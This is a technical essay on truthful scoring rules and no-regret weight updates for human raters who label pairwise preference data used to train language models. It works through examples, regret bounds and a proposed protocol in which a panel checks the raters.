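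In their counterexample, all experts start with equal weight, one believes 0.5, and the rest report 0. With five experts and η = 0.4, the other four each fall to 0.6 of their weight if y = 1 and keep all of it if y = 0. The same amount of weight is therefore a larger share when y = 1, so the first expert gains by reporting slightly above 0.5, which improves its score when y = 1 and worsens it when y = 0. An honest report of 0.5 gives this expert an expected share of 22.82%, while a report of 0.56 gives 22.85%. The gain is very small, even with a large η, but the honest report is no longer the best one, and an expert who wants the best one has to guess what the others will report.

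Their remedy is the weighted-score update. Write π for an expert's share, ℓ for their Brier loss in the round, and m for the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their shares. Then

new share = π · (1 − η(ℓ − m)).

Experts who do better than average take share from those who do worse, and the shares always add up to 1. The formula adapts a betting scheme from *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008). In that scheme, players stake money on their forecasts and divide the pot according to how their scores compare. In the weighted-score update, each expert instead stakes a fraction η of their share.

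An expert's own loss ℓ also enters the average m with weight π, so its total effect on the expert's new share is −ηπ(1 − π)ℓ. This effect is linear in ℓ, and nothing else in the formula depends on that expert's report. The expert therefore maximizes their expected share by minimizing their expected Brier loss, which means reporting b.

In the five-expert example, the honest report of 0.5 now gives an expected share of 21.60%, and a report of 0.56 gives 21.58%. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) describes the general rule that an update is truthful if an expert's next share falls linearly as their proper loss rises.

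With K experts, T rounds and η = √(ln K / T), Freeman and colleagues prove that the learner's regret is at most

2√(T ln K).

The proof uses the best expert's share, which starts at 1/K and can never exceed 1. The factors that multiply it over all the rounds therefore have a product of at most K. Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x² for x at most 1/2, gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηT. The first term grows as η shrinks, because the learner is slower to find the best expert, and the second grows with η, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The chosen η makes the two terms equal. Since experts report honestly, the bound holds against the best expert's beliefs as well as their reports. For ten experts, the bound is about 0.03 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.003 after a million.

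Making the update truthful seems to add little regret in practice. Freeman and colleagues ran the truthful update on FiveThirtyEight visitors' forecasts of 267 American football games in one season. Its regret was almost identical to that of the standard multiplicative update, though Hedge, which multiplies weights by e^(−ηℓ), did better than both.

A learner may not need exact honesty, either. Frongillo and colleagues show that under Hedge, any report more than 4η from the expert's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other experts do. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and the η they recommend, reports should stay within about 0.02 of beliefs. Their bound on regret against the true beliefs is 2√(10T ln K), roughly three times the bound for the weighted-score update. The bound also covers experts who plan several rounds ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning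 under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) later gave an exactly truthful algorithm for such experts.

Some projects pay for only one rater per pair, so the learner sees one report per round instead of K. The weighted-score update for this case has regret of order T^(2/3), and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) proves that this algorithm can't do better in the worst case. Zimmert and Marinov obtained regret of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, by subtracting a small correction from the losses. Other projects select a panel rather than a single best rater, and *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the setting to a learner that picks m experts each round.

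### Feeding the update bits

In all these papers, experts can report any number between 0 and 1. None of them covers experts who can report only 0 or 1. The calculations from here on extend their results to that case and do not appear in the papers.

When p is 0 or 1, the Brier loss (p − y)² is 0 for a correct call and 1 for a wrong one, so an expert's total loss is their number of errors. Under the weighted-score update, an expert who wants a larger share of the weight tries to make as few errors as possible, and so honestly names the side they think is more likely. The regret bound also stays the same, so the learner's expected number of errors exceeds that of the most accurate expert by at most 2√(T ln K).

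However, the bound is now relative to a weaker benchmark, the best expert's labels instead of the best expert's beliefs. An expert who correctly believes the probability is 0.7 has an average loss of 0.30 a round when reporting a label, compared with 0.21 when reporting that belief.

Reporting bits also doesn't fix the problem with shares. Suppose again that five equally weighted experts are scored with the standard Brier update and η = 0.4. Four report 0, and the fifth believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.45. If the fifth expert honestly reports 0, all five weights change by the same factor and the expert's share stays at 20%. If the fifth expert reports 1, the expected share is 20.4%. With these numbers, reporting 1 gives the fifth expert a higher expected share whenever their belief is above 0.425. The weighted-score update moves this threshold back to 0.5.

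In the worst case, bits don't look bad. A wrong label means that the expert's belief was at least 0.5 away from the outcome, so an expert's error count is never more than twice their true absolute loss. A randomizing learner that uses bits therefore stays within a factor of about 2 of the best expert's beliefs, which is lower than the 2.62 that Roughgarden and Schrijvers could prove for truthful probabilities. (The 2.62 is an upper bound, and the true figure may well be smaller.)

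Their simulation gives a different impression. Ten experts switched at random between well-informed and badly informed spells. After 200,000 rounds, learners that received honest probabilities had about 1.003 times the best expert's loss, while the learner with the absolute-loss update, whose experts reported only 0 or 1, was still at 1.14. Since |p − y| and (p − y)² are equal when p is 0 or 1, the Brier update would have treated those reports the same way, so the gap comes from the reports, not the update. This is one synthetic data set, but I'd give it more weight than the worst-case ratios as a guide to ordinary data.

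Rewarding accuracy also interferes with the usual way to recover a probability from binary labels, which is to average many of them. Averaging works if each rater says "A" with the probability they assign to it, but a rater who wants to be right always gives the answer they think is more likely. A rater who assigns "A" a probability of 0.7 expects to be right in 70% of cases by always saying "A", but in only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) by saying it 70% of the time. If every rater assigns "A" that probability, every label is "A", and collecting more labels only makes the pair look more one-sided.

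### A loss that more rounds can't remove

To see how much a bit discards, take an expert who is calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number. In half the rounds this expert's belief in A is 0.55, and in the other half it is 0.95. The label is "A" every time, and it is right in 75% of rounds. (If B were the favourite in some rounds, the figures would be the same with the sides swapped.)

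| Forecast | Brier loss when b = 0.55 | Brier loss when b = 0.95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | 0.2475 | 0.0475 | 0.1475 |
| The label, counted as 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The label, counted as 0.75 | 0.2875 | 0.0875 | 0.1875 |

A developer who treats each label as certain loses 0.25 a round. Once enough outcomes show that this expert's labels are right 75% of the time, the developer can treat each label as a probability of 0.75, which reduces the loss to 0.1875. Using the expert's beliefs would have reduced it to 0.1475, but the developer can't remove the remaining 0.04 because the data don't distinguish a belief of 0.55 from one of 0.95.

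Always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 a round. The expert's beliefs reduce that by 0.1025 and the recalibrated labels by 0.0625, so reducing the beliefs to bits loses about two-fifths of the improvement. This gap of 0.04 a round persists however long the algorithm runs, while average regret shrinks. With ten experts, the weighted-score bound on regret falls below 0.04 a round after about 5,800 rounds and keeps falling.

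The 0.04 follows from a general identity. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the Brier loss of any forecast into miscalibration, information lost by compression, and uncertainty that remains even with full information. The compression term, known as "grouping loss", is the average variance of the full-information probability among cases that received the same score. Here, the beliefs behind a label of "A" are each 0.2 away from their mean of 0.75, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates grouping loss for neural networks.

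Calibration checks can't detect this loss. An expert whose "A" counts as a probability of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time looks perfectly calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a starker example, in which the true probability is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the rest. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but loses 0.16 more per round than one who can tell the two groups apart.

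The identity also shows how large the loss can get. All the beliefs behind one binary label lie within an interval of length 0.5, so their variance is at most 0.0625, and about 0.021 if a calibrated expert's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With five scored labels whose cut-offs are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each interval has length 0.2, so the variance is at most 0.01, and about 0.003 if the beliefs are spread evenly. Our expert's 0.55 and 0.95 would fall under different labels, and after recalibration there would be no loss. A short scale therefore avoids most of the loss caused by binary labels, as long as the developer keeps its labels distinct.

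None of this matters to a developer who only needs to know which response to show, because both beliefs favour A and one bit is enough to report that. The 0.04 matters when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to train a reward model or to decide which pairs need more raters.

One-bit reports also affect which rater the learner gives the most weight. Call the expert above Xenia, and suppose that a second rater, Yusuf, is right 76% of the time in every kind of round and always believes the side he favours has a 0.76 chance of being right. Xenia's beliefs have an average loss of 0.1475 a round and Yusuf's 0.1824, so a learner that receives probabilities moves its weight to Xenia. But Xenia picks the wrong side in 25% of rounds and Yusuf in 24%, so a learner that receives only bits moves its weight to Yusuf. That is the right choice if the developer wants the fewest wrong picks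 from one rater, but the wrong one if the developer wants the best probabilities, and more data will only move more weight to Yusuf.

### Combining several raters

One-bit reports also distort the result when a learner combines raters. Suppose three raters with equal weight put the probability that A is better at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99. Their average is 0.63, which favours A, but their labels are B, B and A, so B wins the majority vote. Voting can also overstate the raters' confidence. If all three put the probability at 0.55, they vote unanimously for A, which looks far more decisive than the first case even though the average probability is lower.

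Adjusting the weights is a poor substitute for the missing probabilities. To overrule the other two, the third rater would need more than half of the total weight, and would then also overrule them in rounds where the third rater's probability is only 0.51 and they are nearly certain. Each rater's weight changes slowly, but a rater's confidence can change completely from one pair to the next.

Xenia and Yusuf illustrate what a learner can lose, assuming their errors are independent of each other. A learner that receives only their labels can do no better than follow Yusuf whenever they disagree, which makes it right 76% of the time. If both instead report probabilities, the learner can average them with equal weight. When Xenia gives A a probability of 0.95 and Yusuf favours B, giving A 0.24, the average is 0.595 and the learner chooses A. When she gives A only 0.55, the average is 0.395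 and it chooses B. The learner is then right in 95% of Xenia's confident rounds and 76% of the others, or 85.5% overall.

Under the weighted-score update, the learner would eventually lose that advantage. Freeman and colleagues show that their bound still holds if the learner averages the reports, weighted by each expert's share, instead of following one expert at random, but the bound compares the learner only with the best single expert. Xenia's lower Brier loss increases her share until it passes 84%. From then on the average always falls on her side of 0.5, so the learner makes the same picks as she does and is right 75% of the time.

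## What event should a rater's probability be about?

A learner can compare Xenia's 0.95 with Yusuf's 0.24 only because both are forecasts of the same outcome y. Ordinary preference data include no such outcome, so a rater's statement "I'm 70% confident that A is better" can't be checked against a later outcome until the developer says who decides which response is better, and when.

Suppose our rater is again comparing the two explanations of compound interest, A with the pocket-money story and B with the formula. The honest answer depends on the question:

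| Question | Honest answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the maths teacher who checks the work pick A? | 0.4 | The teacher's verdict |
| Will another rater, drawn at random, pick A? | 0.6 | That rater's choice |
| Will you pick A again next week? | 0.9 | Your choice next week |
| Will a twelve-year-old who asks this question pick A? | 0.8 | The child's choice |
| How much better is A? | "A little" | No yes-or-no event |

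A rater who is asked only how confident they are could honestly give any of the four numbers. Suppose they report 0.9 based on their own tastes, but the developer scores that number against another rater's choice, which has a 0.6 probability of matching theirs. Their expected Brier loss is then 0.24 + (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.33, while someone who always reports 0.5 has an expected loss of only 0.25. A learner would therefore reduce the weight of an honest, well-informed rater who had answered a different question.

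### An expert or an answer key

Some tasks have an answer key, such as a program's tests, and checking against it takes almost no effort. But a key settles only correctness, and both explanations of compound interest may be correct. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most comparisons have no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different responses. The usual substitute is an expert's verdict.

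Expert verdicts are expensive, and each one provides little evidence of how careful a rater is. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer A, and both the expert and the rater are careful. They agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time. On a pair where 95% prefer A, the careful rater would agree about 90% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels per annotator an ideal test would need to tell careful annotators from less careful ones. On three of four public datasets, where many pairs are close calls, it needed 100 to 500. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred of them. A company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to assess them.

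Randomly checking a few pairs is still enough to make honest reporting a rater's best strategy, but finding out which raters are good takes hundreds of verdicts.

Scoring against an expert also changes what raters try to predict. If the teacher likes formulas, our rater should report 0.4, even if they are sure that children will enjoy the story. This suits a developer who wants to apply its own standards. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explicitly treat the developer's preference, rather than a crowd's, as the one worth learning.

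### Other people's choices

A preference probability usually means the share of people who prefer one response. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, define it as the proportion of the human population with that preference. This share is not the same as the chance that a panel prefers the response. If 60% of raters prefer A, one rater drawn at random picks A with probability 0.60, a majority of five does so with probability 0.68, and a majority of 25 with probability 0.85. A reward model trained on the first probability would score A 0.41 higher than the other response, and one trained on the last would score it 1.70 higher. The form therefore has to specify whether raters should estimate a share of people or the result of a vote, and how many people vote.

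The Brier rule can score a forecast of the share without any change, because the average loss over a panel's votes is lowest when p equals the share that went to A. A single vote from a randomly drawn person creates the same incentive as a large panel, with more luck in the score. One extra vote on a tenth of the pairs adds 10% to the number of labels. (The voters need a reason to answer honestly too, which is the problem that peer prediction tries to solve.)

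Liu and colleagues propose writing this reading into the instructions for their ordinal-feedback method. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think A is better than B, and "slightly worse" that 25% do. On a five-step scale, the labels would then enter the training loss as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This improves on undefined labels because one can check the stated percentage by polling a panel. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects to the general practice of treating ordered labels as soft probabilities because it lacks a model of how people choose the labels.

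Instead of such a model, Liu and colleagues assume that raters are unbiased, meaning that a rater's expected label on any pair equals q, the share of the population that prefers A. They concede that no individual annotator has access to q, and rely on errors cancelling out. As precedent they cite Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets lean in particular directions, so errors about preferences may not cancel as well.

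The assumption is mild for binary choices, because raters in a random sample only have to report their own preferences. Under the 75% guideline, they have to estimate what other people prefer. Even if raters knew what share of people preferred an output, the fixed cut-offs would still cause rounding bias. For example, if every rater knew that q = 0.7, they would all tick "slightly better", and the average would be 0.75.

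### Can one rater know the share?

People rely on their own view when they estimate other people's. In an experiment recounted in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), about half of the students asked agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of others would agree, while those who refused predicted 30%. The paper credits Dawes with observing that this can be rational, because your own view is a sample of one from the population.

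The effect is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose a rater starts out thinking that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and their only evidence is their own preference. Their best estimate of the share who agree with them is then 2/3.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They asked 1,799 participants questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They asked each question twice, and also asked how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two participants agreed only about half the time. The typical guess was that about two-thirds of people would agree, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Guesses rose only on the questions where agreement was highest. If raters of AI responses did the same, most of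 their estimates would convey only a binary choice, with 0.67 meaning A and 0.33 meaning B.

Averaging wouldn't correct such reports. When 90% of raters prefer A, nine in ten report 0.67 and the rest report 0.33, so the average is 0.63, even though these raters may be calibrated across all pairs. Calibrated reports can't also be unbiased unless raters know the true shares exactly, because calibrated reports otherwise vary less from pair to pair than the shares do, and unbiased reports vary at least as much. Scoring rules encourage raters to be honest about what they don't know, and the average of honest, partly informed reports is usually too close to the middle. A developer who trains on such averages will underestimate how lopsided preferences are.

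Even when paid for accuracy, people may predict others' judgments poorly. In *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), 34 crowdworkers decided whether comments from a Reddit forum broke its rule against rudeness. They also forecast whether at least five of six other raters would take the same side, and earned ten cents for each correct forecast. Their forecasts were right 62% of the time. Always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time, as calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. In *Do we know others' visual liking?* (Niimi and Watanabe, 2014), participants rated objects such as cars and chairs and predicted the average rating. Their predictions tracked the true average no better than their own ratings did. None of these studies used AI responses, but they give little reason to expect that one rater can tell a share of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

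A panel's vote also measures popularity, so a minority view can be lost in both the vote and the forecasts. A rater who prefers B but expects most people to choose A should report a high probability for A. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites research in which majority votes on annotation tasks typically reproduce a Western, white, male perspective, which later users of the data treat as fact. Developers can choose the panel's make-up deliberately and state it in the question. They can also ask for the rater's own choice alongside the forecast, as Koshy and colleagues and Marti and colleagues did.

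### The rater's own second answer

The cheapest outcome to collect is the same person's answer when asked again. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose putting duplicate pairs in an annotator's queue and counting how often the two answers match. In their model, an annotator either attends fully to a pair or flips a coin. If attentive annotators always remember what they prefer, their two answers match 100% of the time, even on pairs that divide the population, while coin-flippers' answers match 50% of the time. With an expert's answer as the check, attentive annotators would match it 58% of the time on our 70–30 pair, and coin-flippers 50%.

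Real preferences are less steady. In the three-day repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again in 74% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better", though the groups contained only 46 and 29 comparisons. The 88% that Marti and colleagues measured came from repeats within one sitting, so some people may have repeated an answer they remembered.

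The repeat choice doesn't work for scoring probabilities because the rater controls it. Someone who reports 1 and makes sure to choose A again has a Brier loss of zero every time, while an honest rater who reports 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24. Raters can also be consistent without reading the responses. A rater who always picks the shorter response will match themselves perfectly, and the coin-flip model doesn't account for this kind of carelessness. Duplicates can catch random clicking, but a developer should not base payment for stated probabilities on them.

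### Users

If children will use the product, their choices are arguably the outcome that matters most. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company can't easily check users with duplicates or known answers, because users write the prompts. It could still use their clicks as outcomes at little cost, by showing raters a pair that a user has already judged, hiding the user's choice, and asking them to forecast it.

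However, users don't always click on the output they prefer. Cai and Li model the chance that a user clicks on A as 1/2 + η(q − 1/2), where q is the chance that an attentive user prefers A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 80% of attentive children would prefer story A and η is 0.5, A gets 65% of the clicks. A rater who knows this should report 0.65, because the scoring rule rewards predicting clicks.

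To filter out careless users, Cai and Li generate the two responses with models of different strength and look for users who favour the stronger model. The method needs an outside estimate of how much stronger that model is. If users choose its response 60% of the time, they may all be attentive and the two models may be close in quality. Or the users may be mostly guessing (η = 0.2) between models so unequal that every attentive user would choose the stronger one's response. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style will also look careless.

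Using another language model in place of users would cost less, but so far language models have predicted users' choices poorly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries. On the comparisons with a clear preference, a language model that saw the same responses and the user's stored memories predicted the choice 59.6% of the time. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Always guessing the more common choice would have done about as well.

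### Confidence is not strength

The probability of any of these events doesn't measure how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same reward gap. In their illustration, the medical correction is worth 100 and a small polish is worth 0.2. If 0.2 were the Bradley–Terry gap, raters would choose the better response only 55% of the time, but people spot a typo far more reliably than that.

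Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal data can pick the developer's most preferred model in every case, however many comparisons it has. Ordinal data record only which response is better. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about medicine, so prefers model 1 overall, while another cares more about style and prefers model 2. Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical data. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

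The theorem doesn't show that binary data usually lead to the wrong model. If one model is better on every prompt, binary choices are enough to identify it. The theorem also isn't an argument for probabilities. If both developers reported how sure they are instead of just naming the better answer, the data would still be identical, because both are certain about both prompts and would report only 0s and 1s. The same would happen if raters forecast the choices of a panel that is unanimous on each prompt. Probabilities reveal the strength of a preference only under a further assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model's fixed link between the size of the gap between two responses and the chance of choosing the better one.

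Measuring how strongly a rater prefers one response requires a separate question. Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with the other. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas "much better" is not a fixed multiple of "slightly better". Their labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated, so nothing rewarded them for answering accurately. Raters could instead forecast the amount a panel will report and be scored by squared error, which rewards honest expectations for dollar amounts just as it does for outcomes coded 0 or 1. But this would measure what the rater expects the panel to report, not how much the rater values the improvement.

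Indirect measures of preference strength also pick up other things. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries response time, stated strength and agreement between annotators. A quick answer may reflect a strong preference, a fast reader or a short text, so the method compares response times only within the same annotator and among texts of similar length. Annotators may also agree strongly about a trivial difference, such as a typo. An audit of NVIDIA's strength labels in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) could not separate a larger gap in reward from less noise. A forced binary choice hides even more. It records a clear preference, a painful conflict and a trivial difference in the same way, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) observes.

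### Questions with known answers

Developers can also mix in pairs whose answers they already trust, known as golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should look like all the others and that their answers should be nearly certain, because nobody can tell a thoughtful choice from a random one on an evenly divided pair. They use a reward model to select the pairs on which its predicted probability is farthest from 1/2, and suggest that experts then remove doubtful cases. Among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme probabilities, the model's prediction matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. They recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because annotators can game a smaller set.

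They tested the idea with 90 annotators on the research platform Prolific. The checks included golden questions and plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who failed at least one, and golden questions separated the two groups better than the instructions did.

So golden questions can help identify who is paying attention, but they can't test whether a rater's 0.7 means 70%, because their answers are nearly certain. Using them alone to score probabilities would reward exaggeration. Suppose our rater thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone would choose A, and a 75% chance that the pair is a close call, with 60% choosing A. The rater's honest probability that another rater picks A is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. But if the developer scores only golden questions, the report counts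 only when A is the obvious winner, so a rater who understands the scheme should report 1. To keep 0.7 the best answer, the developer has to choose the scored pairs without regard to how clear they are, and collect fresh votes on the close calls too.

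## Can the expert-learning guarantees be carried over to preference data?

The expert-learning theorems apply to preference data only if someone supplies the outcomes that the data lack. Hao and Duan (2024) take these outcomes from the developer's customers.

### How the mechanism works

Training proceeds in rounds, which might each last a week. In every round:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of a batch of prompts.
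2. Every rater sees every pair and reports a probability p that A is the preferred response.
3. The developer averages the reports on each pair, giving each rater a weight. All weights start at 1.
4. The developer trains the next version of the model on these averages, using direct preference optimization.
5. Customers use the new model, and the developer learns from their experience whether A was preferred (y = 1) or not (y = 0) for each pair.
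6. The developer multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − η × (the rater's average squared error in that round).

This is the standard Brier update, averaged over a batch of pairs, with η as the step size.

The squared error matters because other sensible-looking rules reward dishonesty. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a platform sets a rater's weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the outcome, to 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

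The 2024 paper assumes that each rater wants the largest possible sum of weights over all rounds. Honesty is then the best policy, because the Brier rule is strictly proper. With K raters, T rounds and η = (2/3)√(2 ln K / T), the developer's regret is then at most

3√(T ln K / 2).

Hao and Duan also prove that the median, like the plain average, can have regret that grows in proportion to T. Their construction needs only one excellent rater, outnumbered by the others. Suppose ten raters are always certain, but one is always right and the other nine are always wrong. The plain average gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, so it loses 0.81 a round, or 810 over 1,000 rounds, while the best rater loses nothing. The median loses 1,000, and the regret bound for the new mechanism is about 102.

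Using the median also gives raters a reason to copy each other if only the median report carries weight. A rater who expects everyone else to report 0.3 then does best by reporting 0.3, whatever they believe.

### What the experiments tested

The 2024 simulations used prompts from Reddit posts, but the researchers randomly generated the raters' probabilities and the customers' preferences. The simulations confirm that the update shifts weight toward accurate raters when outcomes exist, but they provide no evidence about how people report.

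The best rater was easy to find in the later simulations because their reports were within 0.1 of the outcome, while the other four raters' reports were off by at least 0.45. After 500 rounds, the best rater had over 90% of the weight. Real raters may be much closer in quality. Xenia's average loss was only 0.035 lower than Yusuf's. If the best of five raters had that advantage over each of the others, the same update would give the best rater about 39% of the weight after 500 rounds.

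The 2026 paper also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to say whether a radio channel was busy. Radio receivers with noisy readings served as the raters, and the outcomes came from records of channel use. The new mechanism had the highest "win rate" of the methods tested, but this measure counts only the prompts that the original model got wrong and the tuned model got right, so it ignores any that tuning made worse.

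The regret bound is weak at these scales because it depends on the number of rounds, not the number of comparisons. For five raters and 100 rounds, the size of one of the 2024 simulations, it allows an average regret of 0.27 per round. A learner that ignored the raters and always predicted 0.5 would have a regret of at most 0.25. With ten raters and weekly rounds, the bound takes about 125 years to fall to 0.04. Regret in the simulations was much lower than the bound, which covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes. But a developer who wants the guarantee needs to update much more often than once a week.

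### Do the assumptions fit preference data?

In the 2024 model, each rater has one number per pair, called a preference, and believes that the outcome will be 1 with exactly that probability. This merges what the rater likes with what they expect customers to like, although the update rewards only the forecast. The model also assumes that raters can put their beliefs into numbers.

The outcome is a bigger difficulty. Customers normally see one response, so the developer can't learn from their experience which of two they would have preferred without showing them both. The model also requires an outcome for every pair, but if customers chose between the responses in every pair, the developer could train on those choices and would hardly need raters.

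Hao and Duan's 2026 paper avoids this problem by moving to questions of fact. In its traffic example, road sensors can verify reports from people on the spot, but the sensor readings arrive too late to help drivers, so the reports are useful in the meantime. According to the paper, generic crowdsourcing, such as tasks on Mechanical Turk, lacks this kind of verification. Comparing two explanations of compound interest is one of these generic tasks. It also isn't urgent enough to need raters before the outcome arrives, because the explanation that is better today will probably still be better next month. Raters are worth paying for here only if outcomes are too expensive to collect for every pair.

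The model also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, but the 2024 paper introduces them as people who want to pull the result toward their own view. Such raters want weight in order to use it, and each report enters the training data before any outcome can count against it. A proof that honesty maximizes weight doesn't cover them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* deals with raters of this kind.

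### Weight and influence

Even for raters who care only about influence, the truthfulness proof has a gap. The paper defines a rater's benefit as the sum of their raw weights, and the proof maximizes the raw weight. But the developer divides by the total weight when averaging, so a rater's influence is their share of the total. Hao and Duan acknowledge that all the weights fall over time and that only the relative ones matter.

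With one pair per round, their update is the standard Brier update, for which Freeman and colleagues found a counterexample to truthfulness where one rater believes 0.5 and the rest report 0. The paper's truthfulness claim is therefore correct for the benefit it defines, but false for a rater who wants influence. The 2026 paper extends the proof to any increasing function of a rater's expected total weight, but this still doesn't cover a rater's share of the weight. The regret proof has the same gap because its first step replaces every report with the rater's belief.

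In practice the distortion is small. With five raters and η = 0.12, the rater in the counterexample should report about 0.52 instead of 0.5. If the pair is one of 50 in the round, its step size is a fiftieth as large, and the best report is about 0.5004. Still, a developer has no reason to accept even this distortion, because the weighted-score update removes it and has a slightly lower regret bound, 2√(T ln K) compared with 2.12√(T ln K) for Hao and Duan's mechanism.

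### Conditions for the guarantees

With the weighted-score update, the guarantees carry over to preference data under these conditions:

- All raters forecast the same defined event, which the developer states in advance.
- The developer observes the outcome for a random sample of pairs, chosen without regard to the reports.
- Raters can't influence the outcomes or which pairs come up later.
- Raters want to maximize their expected share of the weight in the next round, and have no stake in the trained model or in their rank.
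- The same raters report on every pair.
- The number of pairs with outcomes is large compared with ln K.

A developer can arrange most of this, but can't control what raters want. Large projects also spread their pairs over many people, so the same raters rarely report on every pair. Hao and Duan (2026) leave the case of workers who see only some of the prompts to future work. A developer could let only the raters who judged a pair exchange weight on it. Each rater's share would still fall linearly with their own loss, so reporting honestly would still be their best strategy, but the regret bound assumes that everyone reports in every round.

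### A protocol with a panel

A scheme for ordinary preference data that meets the conditions can be built from parts of these papers, though none of them describes one. The developer recruits a panel of people who are not raters and will not see the raters' reports. For each pair, every rater states the probability that the panel will prefer A. Once all the reports are in, the developer draws a random tenth of the pairs, has the panel vote on them, and uses the votes to update the raters' shares. The training label for every pair, including those the panel didn't vote on, is the average of the raters' reports, weighted by the shares they held before any panel vote on that pair.

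Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, start with equal shares and η = 0.3. They give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the panel prefers A. Their Brier losses are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, with an average of 0.153. Ana's new share is 1/3 × (1 − 0.3 × (0.01 − 0.153)), or about 0.348. The table compares this with the result when the same raters only vote.

| Rater | Report | Loss | New share | Vote | Loss | New share |
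|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.348 | A | 0 | 0.367 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.340 | A | 0 | 0.367 |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.313 | B | 1 | 0.267 |

With votes, Ana and Ben end up with the same share, although Ana was much more confident. Cleo loses more than three times as much share as she does with probabilities, because her vote for B is treated as certainty that B will win, although she thought B was only slightly more likely to win. The training label for this pair happens to be 0.67 either way, but later labels will differ because they depend on the new shares.

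Cleo had no reason to regret her report when she made it. Her share would have risen to 0.366 if the panel had preferred B, so with a belief of 0.4, her expected share was 0.345, slightly more than she started with. If she had reported 0, her expected share would have been 0.334.

The step size of 0.3 makes the changes easy to see but is far too large for a long project. For three raters and 1,000 judged pairs, the recommended step is about 0.033, and the same round would move the shares only to 0.335, 0.334 and 0.331.

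The judged pairs are a random sample, so they represent the rest. If the developer treats each judged pair as a round, the learner's expected regret per pair, averaged over all pairs, is at most about 2√(ln K / n), where K is the number of raters and n is the number of judged pairs. With three raters, 100,000 pairs and 10,000 verdicts, this bound is 0.021. That requires 300,000 reports from the raters and, if a five-person panel decides each verdict, another 50,000 votes.

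### A noisy panel

As with an expert's verdicts, each panel vote provides little evidence about which rater is better, especially on close calls, so learning is slow. Suppose the panel prefers A on 70% of a certain kind of pair, and one rater always reports 0.7 while another always reports 0.6. The first rater's loss is 0.07 lower when the panel prefers A and 0.13 higher when it prefers B, which makes it only 0.01 lower on average. That average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 340 votes.

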